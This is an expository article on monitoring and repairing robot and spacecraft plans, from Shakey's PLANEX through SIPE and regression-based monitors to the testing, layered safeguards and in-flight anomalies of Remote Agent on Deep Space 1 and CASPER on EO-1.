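The 1972 paper describes a filmed run on the real robot. Shakey was to cross one room to reach another and found a box blocking the second door. A plan that named this door would have failed, but PLANEX used a generalised plan, in which variables replaced many of the names of rooms, doors and boxes. It looked for other values that made a kernel true, found a fourth room with a usable door, and sent the robot through it. Fikes and his colleagues give detailed planning times but no figures for how often PLANEX recovered from a failure, so the run shows that recovery was possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it was.

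A 2026 blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes Moose, a modern planner built on these ideas. Moose regresses goals through example plans and replaces the objects with variables to obtain reusable rules. Its developers report that it compares well with leading planners in speed and the number of problems solved.

PLANEX could also correct some flaws in the plans STRIPS produced. Occasionally, one action in a plan undid another. The state was the same before and after the two actions, so the later kernel was already true and PLANEX skipped both. A validator would have accepted such a plan, since it still achieves the goal.

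Errors in the action descriptions were harder to handle, such as a listed effect that never occurs and so keeps PLANEX in an endless loop. Fikes and his colleagues saw three possible fixes, but had no algorithm for any of them. The effect could be removed from the description, preconditions could be added under which it does occur, or the routine that carries out the action could be corrected. PLANEX also treated the robot's sensor readings as correct. Fikes and Nilsson later noted that it did not check whether a sensor might be wrong when a kernel failed, or whether a second look might settle an uncertain fact.

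### From kernels to reasons

SIPE, a planner that David Wilkins developed at the same institute, stores more information about the purpose of each action. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a monitor that uses this information to find problems and possible fixes. As Fritz explains, SIPE records how long an action's effects must last and marks the assumptions behind the plan. In the parcel example, the effect "door open" must last until the robot has gone through. If the door shuts too early, a monitor of this kind can identify the broken link between open and go, whereas PLANEX can detect only that no kernel is true.

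SIPE then applies some of its eight replanning rules, which keep much of the old plan and can insert new goals into it. The result may still have gaps, so the monitor calls the planner to fill them. This is an early form of plan repair. Wilkins assumed that the monitor would receive new information already expressed as facts, so he did not address the difficult task of getting those facts from sensors.

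Pettersson's survey *Execution monitoring in robotics* and a survey by Fritz both appeared in 2005. Fritz found that researchers had paid very little attention to which discrepancies matter for a plan and had never treated the question formally. Much of the later work uses regression to answer it.

### Plans with a flexible order

PLANEX follows the steps in one fixed order, even when the order makes no difference. Suppose the goal also requires the lamp in room A to be off, and the robot can switch it off by driving over a floor switch. The plan is lamp, open, pick, go, drop. After the robot has picked up the parcel, somebody turns the lamp back on. Every kernel after the lamp step requires the lamp to be off, and the first kernel requires an empty hand. No kernel holds, so PLANEX replans, although the robot could drive over the switch and continue the plan.

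A partial-order plan avoids this because it fixes the order of two steps only where the order matters. Here, the *lamp* step can come anywhere before *go*. In the order *open*, *pick*, *lamp*, *go*, *drop*, the last three steps need only the robot in A, the door open and the parcel in hand, all of which are true.

Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, call such a plan viable if at least one permitted order has an ending that works from the current state. If n steps can come in any order, any subset of them may remain, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities, compared with n + 1 for a fixed order. For ten steps, that is 1,024 instead of 11. To avoid testing each possibility separately, Muise and colleagues regress the goal through the plan and combine the resulting conditions in a decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no tests on facts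 that leads to the next action. If several endings work, the diagram gives the first action of a shortest one.

They compared this method with monitoring a fixed sequence, using domains from the planning competitions. It was 2 to 17 times faster and up to 2.5 times more robust, where robustness refers to the range of states in which execution can continue. These domains restrict the order of steps quite heavily. With few restrictions, the number of additional states in which execution can continue can grow exponentially. The original parcel plan works in only one order, so the method would not make it more robust.

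### Is it still the best plan?

If a kernel is true, the plan can still reach the goal, but a better plan may now exist. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged this and justified having PLANEX favor the old plan by the effort needed to make a new one.

Suppose a corridor also connects rooms A and B. The corridor takes 25 seconds and the door takes 10, so the planner chooses the door. While the robot is picking up the parcel, someone opens a gate that shortens the corridor route to 5 seconds. K₃ is true, so PLANEX still sends the robot through the door.

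Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, developed a monitor that can detect such changes. They had worked with robot football teams, which typically observe the state of the game ten times a second and have to decide each time whether to replan. Their method uses information left over from A*, a search algorithm that also came out of the Shakey project. A* ranks each partial plan β by

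f(β) = c(β) + h(β),

where c is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. When the search ends, it leaves a list of alternatives it did not pursue. The monitor keeps this list, along with the alternatives that were impossible at the time, and uses regression to express each value of f in terms of the current state. After a surprise, it recalculates the values that the surprise affects. The current plan α is still optimal if it is valid and

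f(α) ≤ f(β)

for every alternative β that is now possible. Since h is never too high, no way of completing β could cost less than f(β).

If the inequality fails, the old plan may still be the best. The alternative that looks better might not lead to the goal, or it might turn out worse later. Finding out would take more planning, so the monitor replans as a precaution. In tests with simulated failures in well-known planning domains, checking the plan this way was on average about a hundred times faster than replanning. In the corridor example, the monitor would call for a new plan when the gate opens, but would let the robot continue if the corridor became longer.

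### Requirements that extend over time

All these monitors test a state at a particular moment. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) instead uses formulas that describe how a situation develops. The aircraft was a modified Yamaha helicopter, 3.6 metres long. In the test scenario, several aircraft search for injured people after a tsunami and bring them medicine and food. On board, a program called DyKnow turns streams of sensor data into a sequence of states, and the monitor checks the formulas against this sequence as it grows.

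For the parcel robot, a formula could require that whenever the door opens, it closes again within 40 seconds. The monitor checks this by progression, rewriting the formula after each new state so that it describes what still has to happen. If the door opens at second 12, it must close within 40 seconds. At second 30, 22 seconds remain. If the door is still open at second 52, the formula becomes false and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor doesn't need to store the whole history or wait for the plan to end.

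Checking the kernels would not reveal a problem here, because an open door never prevents the delivery. Doherty and colleagues also generate some of the monitor's formulas automatically from the planning model. This saves work and ensures that the monitor checks what the plan relies on, but a person would still have to add the rule about the door.

Doherty and colleagues tested the feasibility of their system in real flights and in simulations that included the aircraft's hardware. They also discuss how to monitor formulas when sensor values are inaccurate, a problem that PLANEX did not address.

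### Every predicted fact, or only the needed ones

STRIPS used about 160 statements to describe a typical state of Shakey's rooms, while K₃ in the parcel example has three facts. A monitor that compared the whole predicted state with the observed one would have to sense far more and, as Fikes and Nilsson point out, would rarely find an exact match. If every mismatch had led to replanning, Shakey would have spent most of its time waiting for STRIPS.

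The saving depends on the model correctly identifying which conditions matter. In the parcel example, no kernel includes the ceiling light because no action has it as a precondition. If the robot's camera needs the light to find the parcel, a monitor based on kernels will not respond to a power cut until pick fails. Small mismatches can also be early signs of a larger problem. A robot that stops 20 centimetres short of its predicted position may still be in the right room, but if a slipping wheel caused the error, the next step could fail.

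Some monitors therefore look for the cause of a mismatch whether or not it affects the plan. Erdem and colleagues describe one for robots programmed in the FLUX language. It compares the effects of each action with the predicted ones and tries to explain any difference. If it finds an explanation, it runs a recovery plan prepared in advance. Otherwise, it makes a new plan. However, it may spend time explaining differences that don't affect the rest of the plan. Model-based diagnosis, which the Remote Agent used on a spacecraft, also infers hidden faults from such differences.

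The fallen plant does not affect the delivery, so a monitor that checks only the kernels never reports it. If the robot makes the same delivery 20 times a day, it can knock the plant over every time someone puts it back up. A full comparison would detect this if the plant is in the model and the robot looks at it. Monitors based on vision-language models can also detect objects that nobody listed. One compromise is to record every mismatch but interrupt the robot only when no kernel is true, though someone then has to read the record to learn about the plant.

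The modeller could instead add "plant upright" to the goal. None of the four actions adds or deletes this fact, so regression carries it into all five kernels. When the plant falls over, none of the kernels is true and PLANEX calls the planner. The planner has no action for picking up a plant, so it reports that no plan exists, and the parcel stays in room A.

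## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: testing a planner that no human would check

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998. In May 1999, when the probe was millions of miles away, an onboard planner took control of it. The planner was part of Remote Agent, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). If a plan went wrong, nobody could walk over to the probe as Shakey's programmers could with their robot.

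Normally, a ground team writes a spacecraft's timed commands and checks them against its operating rules before sending them. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as running the engine for up to 12 hours, worked out the commands itself, and started each plan without waiting for approval. Nobody could catch a bad plan in time, so the team had to find the planner's faults before the flight. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tried to do this and where they think they fell short.

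### Four programs and three models

Remote Agent had four main parts. The mission manager stored the goals for the whole experiment and selected those for the next planning period. The planner turned them into a plan, and the executive broke each step of the plan into commands for the spacecraft's ordinary flight software. The fourth part, Livingstone, used commands and sensor readings to infer which components were working, and suggested repairs. The planner, the executive and Livingstone each had their own model of the spacecraft.

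The planner's model differed from the parcel example, in which one action follows another. A spacecraft does several things at once, so the planner used timelines, each of which tracks one aspect of the spacecraft over time. A period of engine thrust looks like this:

| Timeline | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | standby | thrusting | standby |
| Direction | turning | pointing in the thrust direction | turning |

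The domain model listed what each interval needed. A thrusting interval had to come directly between two standby intervals, while the spacecraft pointed in the right direction, and it used 2,416 watts. The planner started with the initial state and the goals, then added intervals until every interval had the others it needed. If it reached a dead end, it went back and tried another choice.

In a typical problem described in *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000), the model had 18 timelines and 42 types of interval, and the plan had 154 intervals and 232 constraints. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's slow processor. The finished plan fixed everything except the exact times, for which it gave permitted ranges, so a small delay didn't require a new plan.

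### The camera that would not switch off

The team could not count on a real failure during the experiment, so it simulated failures by sending Remote Agent false sensor readings. In one test, the plan called for the camera to be off after a series of navigation pictures, but the camera's switch appeared to be stuck on. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains how the software handles such a fault.

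When the executive issues the command to switch off the camera, Livingstone predicts what the sensors should show if the command works. If the readings don't match, it searches for the most likely explanation. Livingstone's model gives each component several possible modes. A switch, for example, can be on, off, stuck on or stuck off, and a sensor can be working or faulty. Any combination of modes consistent with all the readings is a possible explanation.

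Suppose the camera has one switch, a sensor for the switch's position, and a sensor for the current. If every type of failure is equally rare, the most likely explanation is usually the one with the fewest failures.

| Position sensor | Current sensor | Most likely explanation after an "off" command |
|---|---|---|
| off | no current | everything works |
| on | current | the switch is still on |
| on | no current | the position sensor is faulty |
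| off | current | the current sensor is faulty |

The second row could also mean that both sensors are faulty. But if each sensor fails independently once in a thousand cases, both fail together only once in a million. PLANEX, Shakey's monitor, could not make this comparison because it treated every sensor reading as correct.

In the simulated failure, the readings indicated a problem with the switch. Livingstone recommended the simplest repair, sending the command again. This fixes many faults, and the plan can continue because its steps allow some extra time. Here, repeated attempts failed, and Livingstone diagnosed the switch as permanently stuck.

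The executive then discarded the plan and put the spacecraft into a standby state, where it could safely remain as long as necessary. The executive sent the planner the spacecraft's current state, including the fault, and the mission manager supplied the remaining goals. The planner returned a plan in which the camera stayed on and the other activities left enough power for it.

Recording the fault prevented the loop described in the first section, in which a planner keeps ordering the robot to pick up a parcel that is too heavy. Remote Agent's planner had timelines for the health of some devices, so it could plan around the broken switch. This worked only for devices the modellers had included. Livingstone could report an "unknown" failure when a component behaved in a way nobody had foreseen, but the component had to be in its model.

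The mission's managers were worried about thermal effects and did not want Remote Agent to turn off the real camera. The team therefore kept the simulated fault active throughout the two-day experiment, and Remote Agent never sent the real switch command.

### What to compare a plan with

The planner could fail by finding no plan within the time limit or by producing an incorrect plan. The first failure was easy to detect automatically, but to detect the second, the team needed a definition of a correct plan.

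If the domain model implies all the requirements for operating the spacecraft, and the planner always obeys the model, then every plan is correct. Smith and colleagues wanted to prove the first condition, but they considered this almost certainly impossible in general. Instead, they ran the planner on many test problems and checked the plans.

One check tested whether the planner obeyed its own model. A program translated each constraint in the model into a logical statement of the form

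A → (B ∧ R(A, B)).

If the plan contains interval A, it must also contain an interval B with the time relation R to A. For example, A could be a period of thrust, B a period of pointing in the right direction, and R the relation "takes place during". VAL performs the same kind of check.

Such a check can't find mistakes in the model, and Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself". They therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in first-order predicate logic, a formal language for statements such as "every turn ends before the next picture begins". Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of these requirements, and a test oracle checked each plan against the logical versions. If the modeller had left out the rule against taking pictures during thrust, for example, the oracle could have exposed the gap, provided the separate requirements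 included that rule.

The oracle was not fully independent because the planning team had written the requirements. If the team had left a rule out of both the model and the requirements, only the engineers could have noticed, and a missing rule is harder to spot than a wrong one. The engineers also read the requirements in English while the oracle used the logical version, so a translation error could have gone unnoticed. Smith and colleagues mention both weaknesses and say they had no method for dealing with them.

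### Choosing the test cases

The planner's input included the goals, the state of the spacecraft, the starting time and the duration of each turn. The team described this input with 20 parameters and chose two to ten values for each. These values give about 30 billion combinations, though the operating rules exclude some of them.

Instead of testing every combination, the team chose cases that covered every *pair* of values. Three parameters with two values each show how this works:

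| Case | Camera switch | Camera health | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | working | 12-hour experiment |
| 2 | off | faulty | 6-day experiment |
| 3 | ready | working | 6-day experiment |
| 4 | ready | faulty | 12-hour experiment |

These four of the eight possible combinations include every pair of values, such as a faulty camera with the 6-day goals, so they will reveal any bug that depends on only one or two values. They can miss a bug that occurs only when the switch is off, the camera works and the experiment lasts six days.

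The savings grow with the number of parameters. For k parameters with v values each, the number of cases is roughly proportional to

(v / 2) · log₂ k,

so doubling the number of parameters adds only a few cases. Smith and colleagues call these the all-pairs tests.

When an all-pairs test failed, the cause was often hard to find because the case differed from the normal input in several ways. The team therefore added all-values tests, which changed one parameter at a time from a baseline that was known to work. If parameter i has vᵢ values, this takes

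1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1)

cases. If one of them failed, the changed value was responsible.

The team generated separate sets of tests for three operating situations, for a total of 126 all-pairs cases and 119 all-values cases. Another 22 cases tested the planner's connections to other software. These add up to 267, but the text of the paper gives 289. The difference is 22, so Smith and colleagues may have counted the interface tests twice, but they don't explain it. Bernard and colleagues give a total of about 269.

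### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues counted the bugs that each set of tests revealed. The last column also includes bugs that developers came across by chance.

| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
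| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The simple all-values tests found most of the bugs. Testing pairs helped most with problems where the planner ran out of time, probably because these failures often arise when several constraints interact. Together, the two sets found 88% of the known bugs in the first two rows, but only about half of those in the interfaces and the planning engine. The percentages exclude bugs that nobody found, so the real detection rates may have been lower.

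A new version of the software arrived every six to eight weeks, and each round of testing took 5.6 work-weeks. Running the tests took only 0.1 of those. The testers spent 3.0 work-weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, often because other developers had changed an interface, sometimes without telling them. They spent another 1.5 reviewing results, and the rest reporting bugs and confirming fixes.

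Incorrect plans were easier to investigate than failures to produce a plan. The oracle identified the faulty part of an incorrect plan, and the testers needed two or three days per round to work through these cases. When the planner found no plan, they had to search its records for where it had got stuck, which took eight to ten days.

Smith and colleagues think their tests left several gaps. They chose the parameter values largely by intuition and tested only goals similar to those they expected to use. They also knew of no way to measure how much of the planner's domain model the tests covered, whereas programmers can measure which lines of code a test runs. One bug depended on three values: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the turn between them. The all-pairs tests missed it, and the team found it by chance.

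More problems appeared in early 1999. The team had designed its tests for turns of no more than 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The mission's managers also limited engine use to about 12 hours, so the team had to replace its six-day experiment with a two-day one. This removed the spare time between activities, and the planner often ran out of time while backing up from bad choices. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that problems found outside the formal tests led to 22 change requests for the planner that year.

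There was no time to repeat all the tests for the new experiment, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to replace a failed plan. A new plan could start at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. The team used its knowledge of the model to find 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, then ran 88 tests at, near and between these times. The tests revealed two more bugs. They also suggested that the planner would fail for about 0.5% of starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

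### Limiting the damage

In addition to these tests, the mission had a safeguard: ground controllers and the spacecraft's existing fault protection could each shut down Remote Agent with a single command. A small program controlled all messages between Remote Agent and the flight software. After a shutdown command, it cut off communication, then stopped Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues say this control helped persuade the mission's managers to allow the experiment.

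A bad command could still cause harm before anyone shut the program down. Engineers therefore reviewed the commands recorded during normal test runs, and software checked the recorded commands against the flight rules. These reviews covered rehearsals of the experiment, not the plans Remote Agent would make in space.

The team ran most of its tests on ordinary computers with simple simulators, which could simulate several days of flight in under an hour. The most realistic test equipment, which included spare spacecraft parts, ran in real time, and the team completed only ten tests on it in four weeks. The team used this equipment mainly to test normal operation and safety, for example by running a script that deliberately used too much memory and processing time.

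Fixing a bug could introduce a new one, and thorough retesting became harder as the flight approached. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every change. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. When a request was rejected, the team left the bug in place and tried to avoid the situations that would trigger it.

### Monday and Tuesday

Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday, 17 May. The team had planned to start with an easier 12-hour experiment, but an unrelated spacecraft fault had delayed them by a week, so they went straight to the two-day version.

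The planner's first search caused concern because a graph on the ground showed it backtracking much more often than it had in a rehearsal the day before. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that it had backtracked more because the spacecraft's list of asteroids for the navigation pictures differed from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem from the one it had been tested on. Bernard and colleagues regard this as evidence that the planner could handle late changes. It also shows that a careful rehearsal can differ from the flight without anyone knowing.

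The simulated camera fault and the replanning went as expected, and the engine started. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the plan had stopped. The executive could still receive simple commands, so the team used them to collect information before ending the experiment. The team estimated that it had met 70% of its objectives.

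The fault was in the executive, which never reached the end of the thrust period even though the plan included it. The oracle could not have found this error, because it checked the plan and did not test the program that would carry it out.

Jónsson and colleagues argue that a plan's validity depends on the executive as well as the domain model. They define a valid plan as one that a particular executive can recognise as executable. This definition rules out plans that are too vague or too complicated for the executive to use. But it describes what the executive can do when it works properly, so a plan can meet the definition and still fail because of a bug in the executive. Livingstone didn't help either, because it modelled the spacecraft's hardware, which was working.

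### An event between two lines of code

The executive ran several threads, which are parts of a program that take turns using the processor. Two of them depended on messages from each other. When a thread had finished its current work, it checked a counter to see whether a new message, or event, had arrived. If the counter had not changed, the thread went to sleep until the next event. In flight, something like this happened:

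| Step | First thread | Second thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks the counter and finds no new event | |
| 2 | | sends an event, which increases the counter |
| 3 | goes to sleep until the next event | |
| 4 | | waits for an event from the first thread |

The first thread went to sleep after the event had already arrived, and the second waited for a reply that would never come, so the two were deadlocked. This could happen only if the event arrived in the short time between the check and the sleep. If it had arrived before step 1, the check would have detected the changed counter, and if it had arrived after step 3, it would have woken the thread.

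The check and the start of the wait should have been in one critical section, a stretch of code during which other threads cannot interfere. The second thread then could not have sent its event between them.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that about 3,000 earlier runs on Earth had not triggered the deadlock. That record is compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in a thousand. If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.001. The rate in space could also have been different, because the order in which threads run depends on the processor's other work.

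Bernard and colleagues conclude that they concentrated too much on the domain models. They had expected that running many test problems would also test the underlying programs. That expectation was reasonable for old code that had already worked with many models, but less so for newer code. They recommend using formal methods to check the reasoning and execution programs. Several missions could share this work because those programs stay largely the same.

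### The same error in 1997

NASA researchers had already found an error of the same form in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they examined that part two years before the flight with a model checker called SPIN. A model checker tries every possible order in which the threads of a simplified program can run, while ordinary tests try only the orders that happen to occur.

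The 1997 study examined how the executive protected conditions that its tasks needed. For example, if a task needed the camera on, it locked that condition so that no other task could turn the camera off. Whenever something changed, a background program checked whether the locked conditions still held. Havelund and colleagues wanted to verify that every task released its locks before ending, and that the affected tasks always stopped when a locked condition failed.

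The executive was written in Lisp, which SPIN could not read, so the researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of its code to a 500-line model in SPIN's language and limited the number of tasks and conditions. This took 12 person-weeks, and the verification took about another week. SPIN explored each version of the model, with up to 200,000 states, in no more than 20 seconds.

Havelund and colleagues found five errors, four of which depended on the timing of threads. One was the same gap between checking the counter and going to sleep, but in the background program, and they recommended closing it with a critical section. The executive's programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors.

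The study didn't prevent the deadlock in space because it was meant to evaluate the method and covered only part of the executive. When developers later wrote the code that failed in 1999, they repeated a mistake that the study had found elsewhere.

After the flight, the same research group tested whether its tools could have caught the deadlock. The Remote Agent team gave the group the code on Friday but did not say where the error was. Some members read the code and selected about 700 suspicious lines. The others modelled the main parts in Java without being told what their colleagues suspected. By Sunday, they had found the deadlock with the help of a tool that translated the Java program for SPIN.

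The test was only partly blind. The researchers knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. People had also narrowed down the code before the model checker ran. The experiment shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but not that it would have found the error in the whole executive without such help.

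Both models also left out many details, and nobody had proved that these simplifications preserved every error. A model checker, like a plan validator, can therefore miss a bug in something that the model leaves out. However, all the errors that SPIN found in the 1997 model were real errors in the Lisp code.

### Six hours on Friday

The Remote Agent team found the cause of the deadlock by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction. Overnight, the team prepared and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives. On Wednesday, mission managers approved the experiment but decided not to send the correction to the spacecraft because there had not been enough time to test it. The bug seemed unlikely to reappear within six hours, and the team had a procedure ready in case it did.

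The deadlock did not recur on Friday. Remote Agent handled three more simulated failures. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped communicating, attributed a fault to a sensor rather than to the device it measured, and switched to a different set of thrusters when one appeared to be stuck off. JPL reported that the experiment had met 100% of its objectives. Most of these required the software to demonstrate an ability, such as replanning after a failure, so one success was often enough. None included a failure rate, and Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of the software's reliability.

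Another unplanned problem occurred when a message about the engine's state failed to reach Remote Agent during engine start-up. According to Nayak and colleagues, the software correctly stopped the start-up sequence because it had received no confirmation. But its record of the engine's state was wrong from then on. Livingstone could identify a faulty sensor from inconsistent readings, but in this case a reading was missing.

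The mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent completed the rest of the experiment. Bernard and colleagues could not determine why the message had been lost. They had known that the software was vulnerable to lost messages and that resending the sensor values at regular intervals would solve the problem, but they had considered this unnecessary for a short experiment.

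## The EO-1 satellite: continuous replanning behind several layers of checks

Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for only a few days. In 2003, JPL and its partners began testing a planner on another NASA spacecraft, the satellite Earth Observing One (EO-1), and by 2005 its operators were using the planner in their normal work.

EO-1 took pictures of the Earth from an altitude of 705 kilometres. NASA launched it in November 2000 to test new cameras, and it had finished its main mission before NASA added the planner. Its operators usually chose targets 6 to 12 days in advance, which was too slow for a flood or a volcanic eruption. The satellite could also contact the ground only about eight times a day, for ten minutes each time. The new software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, could analyse a picture on board and change the satellite's plan without waiting for people.

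### From a hot spot to a new plan

*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes a typical case. The ground team sends the satellite a list of targets that includes Mount Etna. The onboard planner, CASPER, schedules a picture of the volcano, and the satellite takes it with Hyperion, a camera that records 220 spectral bands.

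The onboard computer is too slow to analyse all 220 bands, so the analysis program reads only 12. It looks for infrared peaks that could come from fresh lava, which typically covers 5 to 30 pixels in an image of 256 by 1,024. If the program finds no activity, the satellite doesn't send the image to the ground. If the program finds some, it gives CASPER a new goal, to photograph Etna again.

CASPER adds the new picture to the plan. The executive, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), then expands each planned activity into commands. For a single picture, the satellite has to turn towards the target, calibrate its instruments, record the data and turn back. SCL passes the commands to the flight software, which controlled the satellite before the experiment and also carries out commands from the ground.

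CASPER needs tens of minutes to change a plan, while SCL responds within seconds and the flight software within one second. SCL tests a command's preconditions before sending it, then checks that the satellite has received it. Once the command has had time to work, SCL also checks for the expected effect.

### Repairing one conflict at a time

CASPER uses a method called iterative repair. It inserts each new goal into the existing plan instead of making a new plan, then looks for conflicts, which are violations of the satellite's operating constraints. It selects a conflict and tries to remove it by moving, adding or deleting an activity, or by describing one in more or less detail. After each change it looks for conflicts again, and it stops when none remain.

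Suppose the second picture of Etna overlaps with a picture of a lake, and the recorder has room for five pictures.

| Pass | Conflict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the two pictures together need more power than is available | move the lake picture to a later orbit |
| 2 | the lake picture would now be the sixth on the recorder | add a transmission to the ground before it |
| 3 | none | stop |

The first repair caused the second conflict, so CASPER can't choose a repair based only on the conflict it removes. It could have deleted the lake picture in the first pass instead. CASPER uses heuristics to choose between possible repairs, and may have to try several combinations before the whole plan works.

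CASPER handles surprises the same way. For example, the instruments often record for a few seconds longer than planned, so the recorder has less free space than CASPER predicted. CASPER replaces the predicted value with the observed one and works out how this affects the rest of the plan. The plan stays as it is unless a later picture no longer fits, in which case CASPER has a new conflict to repair.

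A week of operations included about 100 pictures and 50 contacts with the ground. The pictures alone required about 7,800 activities. A detailed plan for the week would have taken 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had only 32. It therefore planned most of the week in outline, worked out the details only about six hours ahead, and deleted activities once they were over.

### Four guards for one camera

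Hyperion can overheat if it stays on for more than 19 minutes. In *Safe Agents in Space*, Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) list four separate guards against this.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Operators | find the "off" command that follows each "on" command and check the time between them |
| CASPER | plans "on" and "off" as parts of one activity, with a maximum time between them |
| SCL | measures how long the instrument has been on and sends an "off" command if necessary |
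| Flight software | shuts the instrument down if it has been on too long |

The operators and CASPER check the planned commands, so they can catch a plan that leaves the camera on for 25 minutes. If the plan is correct but the "off" command gets lost, only SCL and the flight software can detect the error. The flight software also monitors Hyperion's temperature, so it can respond if the camera overheats after only ten minutes. The flight software doesn't depend on the experiment's software, which runs on a second processor.

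The same four layers prevent the satellite from pointing its instruments at the Sun with their covers open. Tran and colleagues warn that the flight software's protection is not foolproof, so they did not want the upper layers to rely on it. As on Deep Space 1, operators could also cut off all commands from the new software.

### Where the constraints came from

The four guards are less independent than the table suggests. The experiment's team took constraints for both the CASPER and SCL models from the satellite's operating procedures, the operators' spreadsheets, and documents about the flight software's fault protection (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004, *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*). An error in one of these sources could therefore have entered several layers at once.

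To find constraints that the documents left out, the team had CASPER plan pictures that the satellite had already taken, then compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, CASPER's model might lack a rule. The satellite's engineers and operators also reviewed the models. Finally, specialists in areas such as power and navigation listed ways the software could harm the satellite. For each hazard, the team considered a safeguard in every layer and built all those that took a reasonable effort.

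SCL was a separate program, but the team generated some of its checks automatically from CASPER's model. This kept the two programs consistent, and the generated checks could still catch a change in the satellite's state after CASPER had made the plan. They could not catch a wrong constraint in CASPER's model, because they would contain the same error.

In one example, Cichy and colleagues write that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but both the constraint they print from CASPER's model and the generated SCL check require it to be closed. The mistake may be in the explanation rather than the model, but comparing the two programs would not show which is wrong, since they agree either way.

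For ground tests, the team wrote a more independent checker. Its developers worked without knowledge of the two models, and the program looked for violations of the safety rules using only the commands that would go to the satellite. Like the oracle for Remote Agent's planner, it was not fully independent, because its rules came from the same reviews as the safeguards.

The team also chose test cases in a similar way to Remote Agent's team. The satellite's state and goals had 36 main parameters, and even two values for each would have given over 68 billion combinations. So the team instead started with a normal week of operations, varied the parameters at random, mostly within a realistic range, and had the simulator change values unexpectedly during a run. In the first six months, the tests covered more than six years of simulated operations.

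### What went wrong in orbit

In January 2004 the software first took pictures without detailed commands from the ground. In April it first analysed a picture and scheduled another in response. *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, reports that the software had taken over 1,500 pictures by April 2005 and had run for up to three weeks without a break. The paper describes two serious anomalies, and Tran and colleagues describe four others.

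| Date | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | an overloaded processor delayed a routine memory task | the flight software switched off the data recorder |
| 1 April 2004 | a bug in the flight software's time code made a successful step look like a failure | SCL blocked one image analysis and CASPER removed another |
| 15 July 2004 | SCL's model contained an incorrect constraint on the radio | SCL refused to start a transmission, and operators started it by hand |
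| January 2005 | a new analysis program wrote data into CASPER's memory | CASPER failed, and a fault response restarted its processor |
| 31 January 2005 | operators switched on the radio for a contact that was not in the plan | CASPER deleted the next planned contact |
| 26 February 2005 | high processor load delayed the news that a camera cover had closed | SCL repeated the command to close it |

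Only the overwritten memory was a fault that needed a protective response. In the other five cases, a layer responded to a false reading, an incorrect rule or a temporary condition. In none of the six did a lower layer stop a dangerous command from CASPER. CASPER may never have issued one, or the papers may omit such cases, so these cases provide little evidence of how well the guards would have worked against a real hazard.

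The failure on 1 April shows how it could help that the layers worked at different speeds. The satellite had photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, and a program had to prepare the data before two others could analyse them. The preparation succeeded, but SCL's database did not record this. The first analysis was due immediately, too soon for CASPER to change the plan, and SCL blocked it because its precondition appeared to be false. The second was due an hour later, so CASPER had time to remove it from the plan.

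Both programs were wrong, though, because CASPER got its information about the satellite from SCL's database, which contained an incorrect record. Tran and colleagues suggest using two readings for such checks. Hyperion's cover, for example, has one reading for whether it is open or closed and another for how far it has opened.

In July, SCL did not start a transmission because its model required the radio to have the right voltage and current before it was switched on. These readings are meaningless until the radio is on. The constraint had passed every test because the test equipment on the ground had no radio and always reported the "on" values. The next planned command was to erase the pictures from the recorder, but a correct constraint prevented this by allowing SCL to erase them only after a successful transmission. The team removed the incorrect constraint.

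The cause in November was harder to find. In ground tests, the processor was 80% busy at the end of a recording, but in orbit it reached 100%. This delayed a task that scans the memory for errors. The task only has to complete its scans occasionally over 24 hours, but the flight software switched off the recorder when the delay exceeded eight seconds. The available documents did not mention this response, and the team discovered it after two and a half weeks by reading the code. The team then changed the flight software to only log an error.

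### Repair or a fresh start

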